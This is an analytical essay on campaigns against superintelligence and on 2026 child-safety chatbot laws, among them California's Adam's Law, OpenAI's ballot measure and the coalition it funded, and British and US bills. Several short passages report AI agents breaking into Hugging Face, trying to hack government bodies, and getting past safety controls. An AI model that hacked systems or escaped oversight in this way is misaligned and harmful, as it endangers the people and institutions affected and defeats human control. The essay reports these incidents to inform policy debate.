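California responded to parents' appeals with a law on teenagers' conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so the law was in the news the same week as a warning that AI could kill everyone. OpenAI supported the law, but had earlier funded a coalition that promoted a weaker one in parents' name. Other people have cited children as a reason to limit superintelligence, told parents to worry about more immediate problems, or accused campaigners of using children to scare the public. Individual articles and speeches can illustrate these responses, but only a systematic count of coverage could show how common each one is.

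### Children in the case against superintelligence

Of the people Hardin quoted on why they signed the Statement on Superintelligence, only the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt mentioned children. He asked whether AI really needs to "groom our kids" and "turn us all into slop junkies", and said this was what the big companies meant by superintelligence.

Most people in the debate don't use "superintelligence" the way Gordon-Levitt does. A chatbot that grooms children can be far less capable than any human expert, so a prohibition on superintelligence would leave it on sale. His complaint is a good reason to regulate the companies' current products, but he offered it as a reason to support the prohibition.

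The religious leaders in the same announcement didn't mention children. Johnnie Moore wrote about curing diseases and about machines "nobody knows how to control". Walter Kim, another evangelical leader, worried that a careless race would undermine AI's potential to relieve suffering.

Politicians also spoke about danger in general terms when they reacted to Coxon's posts. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, accused AI companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his push for an AI kill switch, and the Republican Ted Cruz, who usually stresses beating China, said guardrails were needed. None of the reactions in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* mentions children, but they are short remarks from the first day or so, and a warning that everyone might die already includes children. Later that month, CNN explicitly linked the danger to children when it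 reported on parents such as Molly Kinder.

In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to partner with the Future of Life Institute on protecting families, according to a notice the institute ran beside Hardin's announcement. The agencies and the institute planned a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The institute gained a prominent conservative partner, but the planned work did not concern superintelligence.

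### Advice that sets extinction aside

A psychologist writing in the parenting magazine ParentMap says parents should fear AI. The psychologist mentions the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but sets aside "doomsday scenarios", jobs and college majors to discuss what children are doing with chatbots in their bedrooms.

The article explains that a therapist, unlike a chatbot, sometimes has to involve the family or push a teenager to talk about something unpleasant. The psychologist has read conversations in which a teenager mentioned suicide and the chatbot briefly acknowledged it, then went back to emojis and small talk. The article advises parents to ask calmly whether their child has ever talked to a chatbot when upset, and to agree on when an adult needs to know.

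One reason to give parents this advice is that they can follow it tonight, whereas they can't do anything at home about a superintelligence. But the psychologist also calls for changes that parents can't make by themselves, such as chatbots that alert a parent or professional when a child is in danger, and compares regulating AI to introducing traffic lights and seat belts. If a parenting article can include a call for laws on chatbots, it could also include advice on how to ask for laws on superintelligence.

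The psychologist hopes that "we'll get our act together in time" to prevent the worst. A reader could easily conclude that the danger is real but that somebody else is dealing with it, and the campaigners fear that most people already believe this.

Near the end of the article, the psychologist writes that researchers don't yet know how to make AI systems reliably reflect human values, and treats this as a reason not to rely on AI for companionship. On his podcast, John Sherman uses the same unsolved problem to argue that everyone's children might die. Parents who accept the psychologist's argument have some reason to listen to Sherman's, but they would still need evidence that AI systems will become powerful enough to kill people.

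### Andrew Ng and the charge of selling fear

Andrew Ng's objection to campaigns that test their messages is part of a larger argument he made in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* in March 2026. He writes that he cares about every child's welfare "as a father", and he supports limits on AI applications that harm people, which could include a law against manipulative chatbots. But he opposes limits on developing AI, and suspects that some groups talk about children mainly because it helps them win such limits.

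Ng compares the campaigns to one that, by his account, oil companies ran for years to spread fear of nuclear power. Fewer nuclear plants meant more pollution from other fuels, which he blames for millions of early deaths. On this view, a campaign can kill people even when everyone who repeats its message means well. But the comparison only works if fears about AI are also exaggerated, which is what the two sides disagree about. Campaigners prefer to compare AI to an untested drug, which assumes the fears are not exaggerated.

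Campaigners can reasonably reply to the charge about testing that a message can test well and also be true. Adam Raine's parents had already sued OpenAI over his death when researchers ran the American message test in October 2025, so their complaint did not come from the survey. The reply is weaker for an organisation whose real aim is to stop AGI and which talks about chatbots because that message polls better.

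Ng suggests asking whether a group holds a consistent position or promotes any concern that might sway the public at that moment. This is a fair test, and the Future of Life Institute does reasonably well on it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration openly pairs protections for children with the prohibition on superintelligence. The institute's advertisements do worse because they omit the prohibition.

Other critics think AI companies themselves are exploiting fear. According to Axios, when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". Ng likewise accuses big companies of exaggerating AI's dangers to block free models that compete with theirs. Many campaigners would agree about the hypocrisy, since they signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe for much the same reason. They would reject the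 claim that the warnings are marketing, and Axios gives them some support by noting that the labs see new models weeks before the public does, so insiders may be warning about things that outsiders haven't seen.

OpenAI has suspected its critics of hidden motives too. In 2025 it subpoenaed Encode, a small AI policy non-profit, and several other groups that opposed its plan to become a more conventional business. Ann O'Leary, then an attorney for OpenAI, said the company was trying to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that OpenAI seemed unable to believe his colleagues "just, like, actually care about this". Encode and O'Leary were soon on opposite sides again, this time in a dispute about children.

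### OpenAI's ballot measure

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to protect children from chatbots. The advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored the bill, and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it. Both organisations then proposed ballot measures, which would have let voters decide directly. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's measure largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems.

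On 9 January 2026 they announced they would support a single measure instead, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to estimate users' ages, give parents controls and undergo independent safety audits. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children and stopped chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence or pretending to be in love with a child, according to Common Sense Media (2026).

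Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, was frank about what the company stood to gain from partnering with Common Sense Media, which had credibility with parents and lawmakers. He said building trust was essential to "the societal license to be able to operate". He also argued that AI helps people solve hard problems and that parents should be able to decide how their children use it. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, said in KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* that he would use any combination of strategies that got protections for children into law.

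There was a decent case for the deal. The measure would have added a lot to the existing law, which mainly required chatbots to disclose that they were AI and to have a procedure for dealing with talk of self-harm. It also didn't need the signature of the governor, who had just vetoed a similar bill.

Other child-safety groups thought the concessions were too great. Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) wrote to four legislative leaders on 4 February with eight objections. Elizabeth Mitchell of Mothers Against Media Addiction was among those who also signed.

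Their strongest objections were about enforcement. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the measure, so parents couldn't have sued under it. The attorney general could have sought penalties only for procedural failures, at $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 if the company had acted wilfully. The definition of "severe harm" covered physical injury but not mental distress, the harm a manipulative chatbot is most likely to cause.

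Some of their other points were weaker. They argued that OpenAI would probably escape the privacy rules because it was a non-profit. But OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form the company had filed with the state two weeks earlier, lists its operating business as a limited liability company whose parent has Microsoft as a member. They also worried that an exemption for commercial uses might cover ChatGPT, which Common Sense Media had named as an example of what the measure was meant to regulate.

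The deepest disagreement was over whether the measure would be a starting point or a limit. Legislators would have needed a two-thirds vote to change it, and their changes would have had to further its purposes. John Bennett, director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told KQED that "we can't just come back and change this in a year or two" if new dangers appeared, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. He also complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone. Common Sense Media insisted that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country, but didn't answer the objections one by one.

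On 10 February, the state allowed OpenAI's side to start collecting the 546,651 signatures it needed. Two days later, Fairplay (2026) and Encode welcomed OpenAI's decision "not to go through with the ill-conceived ballot initiative" and promised to fight any bill that copied it.

In mid-March, a coalition of child-safety and privacy groups sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it withdraw the measure completely. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, said at least seven families had sued the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," the coalition wrote. In April, Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)* still listed the measure as cleared for signatures. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever formally withdrew it.

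OpenAI could reply that lawmakers would be foolish not to consult companies, because companies know how their products work. That is a reasonable argument for letting a company testify and suggest wording, but a much weaker one for letting OpenAI, which is being sued over children's deaths, help write a measure that parents couldn't use to sue it.

### The parents' coalition that OpenAI paid for

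The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which promoted the measure, emailed child-safety groups to ask for their support without mentioning OpenAI. Its website didn't mention OpenAI either. The San Francisco Standard then found that OpenAI was paying for all of it, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. One non-profit leader who had received the emails described "a very grimy feeling". OpenAI had reportedly pledged $10 million to promote the measure, more than the Future of Life Institute was spending on Protect What's Human.

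Gizmodo was not quite right to call the funding secret. OpenAI had publicly backed the measure on 9 January, and the coalition's official name, on a form filed later that month, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But people asked to sign up to a parents' coalition shouldn't have to search state records to find out who is behind it. The confusion also reached the news. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that NBC Bay Area described OpenAI as "joining forces with a group" of that name to bring parents and teachers together. Viewers would naturally have assumed that the group existed independently.

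Gizmodo also pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heads a company that sells age verification, which the measure would have made more valuable. This is a conflict of interest, but there is no evidence that it was the motive. OpenAI had a more obvious reason to want a mild law, since several families were suing it.

Critics have often called the protests against AI "manufactured" because wealthy donors support some of the groups. This episode makes that accusation look selective, since a company with a direct financial interest paid for the coalition, and its organisers left out the company's name when they asked real child-safety groups to join.

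### What became of the measure

Three Californian legislators wrote their own bill, SB 1119, which Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026) endorsed on 26 March. The bill became known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. The legislators describe it in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. It is stronger than the ballot measure on most of the points critics had raised.

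| Question | Ballot measure, as its critics read it | Adam's Law, as its authors describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Can families sue? | No | Yes, over several kinds of violation |
| Does it cover emotional harm? | Not in its definition of "severe harm" | Yes; companies must take reasonable steps against manipulation, flattery and romantic role-play |
| When must a company warn parents? | When its system decides that a child "will" suffer severe harm, with exceptions | When there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or the company knows a child has self-harmed |
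| How could legislators change it? | By a two-thirds vote, and only to further its purposes | By an ordinary majority |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the negotiations, which were sometimes intense, according to a source cited in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it doesn't allow users under 18.

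Altman tried to speak to Newsom about the bill in the last week of August, according to *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026). O'Leary, by then OpenAI's vice president for global policy, wrote to the governor on 28 August to support the bill. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4.

In her letter, published by OpenAI (2026), O'Leary cited the company's "leadership" on the abandoned ballot measure as proof of its long commitment to young people. She didn't mention that other child-safety groups had fought the measure. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that state laws on AI would confuse and overburden companies. It may have sincerely changed its position, and it may also have judged that some law was coming.

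O'Leary wrote that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. She used this to argue that AI is unlike social media and that teenagers should keep access to it. But the same teenager can ask ChatGPT for help with algebra and also talk to it about suicide, so a law for children has to deal with both uses. EPIC noted OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million people of all ages talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts each week.

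Fairplay was already sceptical of OpenAI's conversion. When OpenAI published a child safety plan in April, Fairplay's head, Josh Golin, said in *Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) that Altman was trying to "generate some good PR" with half-measures. Adam's Law is harder to dismiss as PR, because families can enforce parts of it in court. But it changes little for campaigners against AGI, because OpenAI can obey it and keep building superintelligence.

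### Who speaks for children?

Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, were at the centre of the campaign for the law. The lawmakers who wrote the bill opened their announcement with the couple's statement, followed by their own. A photograph published with Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Maria Raine holding a picture of her son as she listens to the speakers at a children's museum on the day Newsom signed the law.

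Some legislators also claimed authority as parents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said she had fought for the bill "not just as a legislator, but as a parent", and Buffy Wicks said that as a parent she wanted to know her children's products were safe. Ng, who disagrees with many of the people campaigning on AI, also wrote as a father. Being a parent can explain why each of them cares but doesn't show who is right. Mothers and fathers appear in roles too similar here to show whether the public treats them differently, as Reshma Saujani believes it does.

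People listen to experts and insiders because of what they know, although their rank doesn't always matter. Axios described Coxon as a "low-level" employee, yet his warnings got far more attention than similar ones from Anthropic's chief executive. The psychologist in ParentMap relies on 30 years of practice, and O'Leary relies on the company's data.

Adults do nearly all the talking. The Adam's Law announcement quoted no teenagers, and O'Leary's letter mentions them only as a percentage. ParentMap quotes a few young people, mostly from online forums. One 15-year-old in a British focus group had a much more ordinary worry than extinction or emotional dependence: "If it's free, they're probably selling my data."

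## Have the campaigns changed laws or companies' conduct?

No country has halted the development of AGI or superintelligence, and AI is now improving faster than when the campaigns began. As of October 2026, no country had a law specific to superintelligence, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's base models have got better at predicting text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

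Campaigners who don't achieve a halt can still win attention, statements from politicians, bills, laws or changes in companies' conduct. These outcomes are easy to confuse, but a politician can call superintelligence dangerous without ever introducing a bill, most bills fail, and a law on chatbots may not restrict AGI research.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) classifies 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who build, use or govern AI, according to what changed. In some, individuals got compensation, an organisation fixed or scrapped a system, or a government or company changed its policy. The paper classifies the rest, including the 2023 pause letter, as "minimal or unresolved".

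The researchers give three reasons why the call for a pause failed: the harms hadn't happened yet, so it was hard to blame anybody for them; the demand was broad; and a pause threatened the commercial plans of a whole industry. By contrast, the British government dropped an algorithm for grading school-leavers within months in 2020, because the harm was obvious and teachers could grade the pupils instead. The researchers chose well-documented disputes, not a random sample, so they can't show how often campaigns fail for these reasons, but the reasons fit a campaign against AGI well. They advise campaigners in this position to start with evidence and procedural safeguards, which is close to what PauseAI UK did with Google DeepMind.

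### The letter to Google DeepMind

At a summit in 2024, Google promised to publish risk assessments of its models and to disclose whether outside organisations had tested them. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, and published a short one 22 days later, according to TIME. PauseAI UK's volunteers asked their MPs to sign a letter of complaint, which the group published that August with signatures from more than 60 politicians.

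*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the signatories wanted Google to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, to say who its outside testers were and when they did the testing, and to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that the British government's AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5. *TIME* had established that the institute didn't get the model before release. Google's statement and *TIME*'s finding can both be true, since Google didn't say when the checks took place.

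Google handled its next major release, Gemini 3 Pro, better. It published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November 2025, and the institute had early access to the model. Zvi Mowshowitz noted on thezvi that Google released the safety results with the model this time, but complained that it hadn't named its outside testers. On 11 December, Google DeepMind (2025) named three companies that had tested its models, including Gemini 3.

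So within four months, Google had done at least part of what the letter's signatories wanted. This is the campaigns' best claim to have changed a frontier company's conduct, but other people were pressing Google over the same promise. Fortune (2025) had accused it of breaking its commitments in April. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records a question to ministers about those commitments on 24 June, and another on 2 July asked about Gemini 2.5 Pro by name. The government answered that it expected every company to stand by its agreements. (PauseAI protested outside DeepMind's office that June, so the questions may not have been independent of the campaign.)

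Google also had a commercial reason to please the British government. In December the two announced a partnership, under a non-binding memorandum, that included access to Google's AI models for public services. The letter probably added to pressure that was already growing. It was well suited to do so because the signatories asked for something easy that Google had already promised, and Google could meet all their demands without delaying the training of its next model.

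### The Westminster Hall debate

Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the parliamentary debate of 10 December 2025, thanked two PauseAI UK staff by name for their help and urged every MP to read the group's briefing, according to the transcript from Parallel Parliament (2025). Sarah Russell, a Labour MP, noticed people from ControlAI in the public gallery.

Mohamed spoke at length about extinction and loss of control, but also about scams, jobs, chatbots and electricity. He ended by asking for an AI bill and perhaps a new select committee, but not for a pause. Other MPs brought up sign-language translation and how image generators portray female solicitors.

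Kanishka Narayan, the minister who replied, said that the vast majority of AI should be regulated "at the point of use". A regulator would then oversee, for example, an employer that uses AI to sift job applicants, rather than the company training the model. Narayan wouldn't promise a bill, and he never mentioned superintelligence in his reply, which is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). He was most specific about children, pointing to a new offence covering AI models built to produce sexual abuse material. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) shows that ministers were still promising regulation at the point of use when Mohamed raised existential risk again in May 2026.

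PauseAI UK can fairly say that it got MPs to debate AI safety for an afternoon, but the debate doesn't seem to have changed the government's policy.

### Counting politicians

ControlAI's list of British supporters passed 100 names in December 2025, after about a year of work, and 125 by the following September. California Insider reported that it includes MPs, members of the House of Lords, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Those bodies together have well over 1,500 members, so fewer than one in ten have signed. The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister.

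The supporters signed a statement that ControlAI wrote, so the group clearly played some part in gaining their public support. Andrea Miotti, its chief executive, says most lawmakers still haven't heard about superintelligence, which would make his staff's briefings more important. But the list can't show whether a briefing changed a politician's mind or reached someone who already agreed. The British signatories also called only for binding regulation.

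A signature means more in Canada, where the statement asks for an international prohibition. By June 2026, ControlAI listed nine MPs and four senators as signatories. One of the MPs, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois's MPs, and two Liberals on the list, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, are former cabinet ministers. Support from rival parties makes the cause harder to dismiss as partisan, but signing does not oblige any of these politicians to vote for anything.

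### How a British ban reached the prime minister

The British superintelligence bill is the best example of a campaign whose work can be traced to an official answer. It began in the House of Lords, where Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked on 29 January 2026 whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he and Baroness Foster both thanked ControlAI for its support. Baroness Foster pointed out that this was the Lords' second debate on the subject within a month.

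Even then, ControlAI wasn't the only influence. Lord Fairfax had opened the earlier debate by citing a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when superintelligence would arrive. A government whip replied that some experts expected AI to surpass human capabilities by 2030, and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute. By July, Berger was leading the push in London through ControlAI, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026).

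ControlAI also worked with the Labour MP Alex Sobel on an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency. The group says more than ten MPs supported it. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Sobel cited the attack in PoliticsHome when he urged the Lords to take up the amendment.

ControlAI wrote the bill to ban superintelligence, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that same day can't have inspired the bill, because MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) had announced it a day earlier.

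On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an international agreement. Coxon, whose posts were widely covered in the news at the time, may well have helped prompt the letter. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. ControlAI published the letter.

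BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI* reports that the government turned down the bill but said it was exploring future interventions. At the Labour conference, Narayan said that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the electricity and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. He saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

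John Buyers, a technology lawyer, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Owners may sue a developer who trains on their material without a licence, but that is very different from a ban on training, and a rich enough company could buy licences. A shortage of data centres isn't a ban either, especially when the government wants to build more of them.

Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but Out-Law notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. The request about the G20 was more successful. Burnham told the conference that he would put AI "centre stage" during the presidency and then develop a "new global code". The code is meant to capture AI's benefits while being clear about its risks, which falls far short of a prohibition. The timing is consistent with the campaign having influenced him, but a prime minister hosting the G20 in 2027 would probably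 have put AI on the agenda anyway.

ControlAI wrote the text of the bill, so it can take nearly full credit for it. It also got a minister to publicly defend the lack of a law, which he hadn't needed to do when hardly anyone was asking for one. But the government was planning different legislation. In July, ministers told the Lords they were bringing forward a "regulation for growth Bill", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026).

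If Britain passes an AI law, several groups will be able to claim credit for it, including two parliamentary committees whose reasons for wanting one do not depend on the risk of human extinction. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, chaired by Sobel, called for a broad AI bill and a single regulator to protect human rights (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). In a House of Commons letter, another committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient "in light of this incident", in which AI had got past safety controls.

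### The rules that took effect

The clearest victories concern children. California passed Adam's Law on chatbots, and New York City and Los Angeles paused pupils' use of AI for a year. The two cities acted about five months after Fairplay called for a pause in schools and two months after it published a model policy. The timing is consistent with Fairplay having had some influence, although both cities chose one year instead of the five years Fairplay wanted. School officials also had their own concerns about cheating and privacy.

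Character.AI restricted chats for minors after press scrutiny and pressure from regulators, before any of the individual lawsuits against it had been resolved, according to Pi and colleagues. In all these cases, parents could describe a harm that had already happened, and the institution had an easy alternative. A school can go back to teaching without chatbots, but a company whose business plan is to build AGI has no similar alternative, so these successes are weak evidence that the same methods would stop it.

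### Warnings from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

The letter can be explained without PauseAI, since its signatories see the newest systems at work every day and published it in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. Campaigners who were asking the same companies to slow down in 2023 could still reasonably feel vindicated, and years of campaigning may have made it more respectable for an engineer to sign. Researchers could find out by asking the signatories, as Struckman and Kupiec did after the 2023 letter.

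In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei explained what he wanted from legislators in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November:

- Companies would have to assess their models' risks and submit to outside testing.
- Evaluators would work inside the labs.
- The government could block risky training.
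- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. A repeated wait of two or three months would still be close to the six months that the 2023 signatories wanted, but it would restrict only what a company does with its newest model.

Coxon's resignation and the summer's break-outs, some of which involved Anthropic's own models, are more obvious causes of Amodei's appeal than anything the campaigners did. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would benefit from rules it had helped to write. Anthropic could afford compliance more easily than a small competitor, but self-interest alone doesn't explain the appeal very well, since government power to block training could cost Anthropic a great deal.

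The companies have moved away from what the campaigns want. In February, Anthropic dropped its promises to pause unilaterally. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about two months after Altman had endorsed a slowdown. Campaigners can reply that they predicted this, since an executive may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. On that view, the chief executives' statements are useful mainly to people arguing for a law.

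### Bills in Congress

| Proposal | Main measures | Closest thing to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A federal Department of Artificial Intelligence; prison terms of up to 20 years | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until safety rules exist |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | A regulator in the Commerce Department; no binding federal safety standards | Power to block dangerous models |
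| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for models' unintended actions | Power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

None of these was law by 4 December 2026. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is the only one that would give the campaigns what they want, and it has the clearest connection to them. Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, eight days before he and Casar unveiled the bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or modify themselves. ControlAI's British bill also restricts "precursors", and ControlAI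 says it has written a draft for the United States. The similar wording suggests, but doesn't prove, that Sanders's staff had read the group's work.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Several AI company employees endorsed it, including researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants a deal with China to end the "reckless competition", did not endorse it. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

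Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the other three proposals. They share much with Amodei's list, particularly the evaluators inside companies and the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a pause and has a Republican backer, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time for campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years.

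Politicians who want these laws mostly cite incidents and insiders. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, *Time*, 2026) linked the American and British bans to fears of AI escaping control, and Sanders argued that companies shouldn't advance a technology whose leaders admit they are losing control. In November a congresswoman cited insiders' warnings rather than marches, asking how many more "engineers and scientists at the world's leading AI companies" would have to warn Congress, according to *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams, 2026).

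Campaigners may still have influenced politicians who didn't cite them, since a politician has every reason to quote a scientist instead of a lobbyist, even if the lobbyist supplied the quotation. They seem to have had much more influence over which remedies politicians considered than over how worried politicians were. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, legislators could have called only for better cybersecurity. Some called for a ban, probably in part because groups such as ControlAI had spent years arguing for one and already had a text ready.

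The best evidence of a campaign's influence would come from the people who made the decisions, as when Kennedy's science adviser credited Women Strike for Peace. Staff who drafted the bills could say whose briefings they used, and early drafts would show which clauses came from outside. Without such evidence, a campaign that takes credit for a bill because it had asked for something similar is relying on timing. By the autumn of 2026, so many people were asking for AI rules that almost any measure would have followed somebody's campaign.

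### The White House accord

On 22 September President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A week later he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

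The accord falls far short of a halt, and Trump has given no sign that he wants one. He signed it three weeks after Coxon's resignation and soon after AI agents were caught trying to hack government bodies in the United States and Australia. The heads of several leading companies had just asked for a slowdown, and they had an obvious reason to prefer voluntary audits to Sanders's bill. The campaigns may have helped by making the bill seem possible, much as a radical group can make a moderate one look reasonable. This is a guess, and the accord might have looked the same without them.

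The accord has also made the campaigners' vocabulary less useful. "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's name for all AI, and an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Trump had said that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". The order didn't change AI's legal definition, but Americans who hear about a ban on superintelligence could now reasonably think it covers the chatbots they already use.

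Still, the accord gives campaigners specific promises with deadlines, as PauseAI UK had when it wrote to Google DeepMind. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that has no auditor by 31 December may face little more than embarrassment if someone notices.
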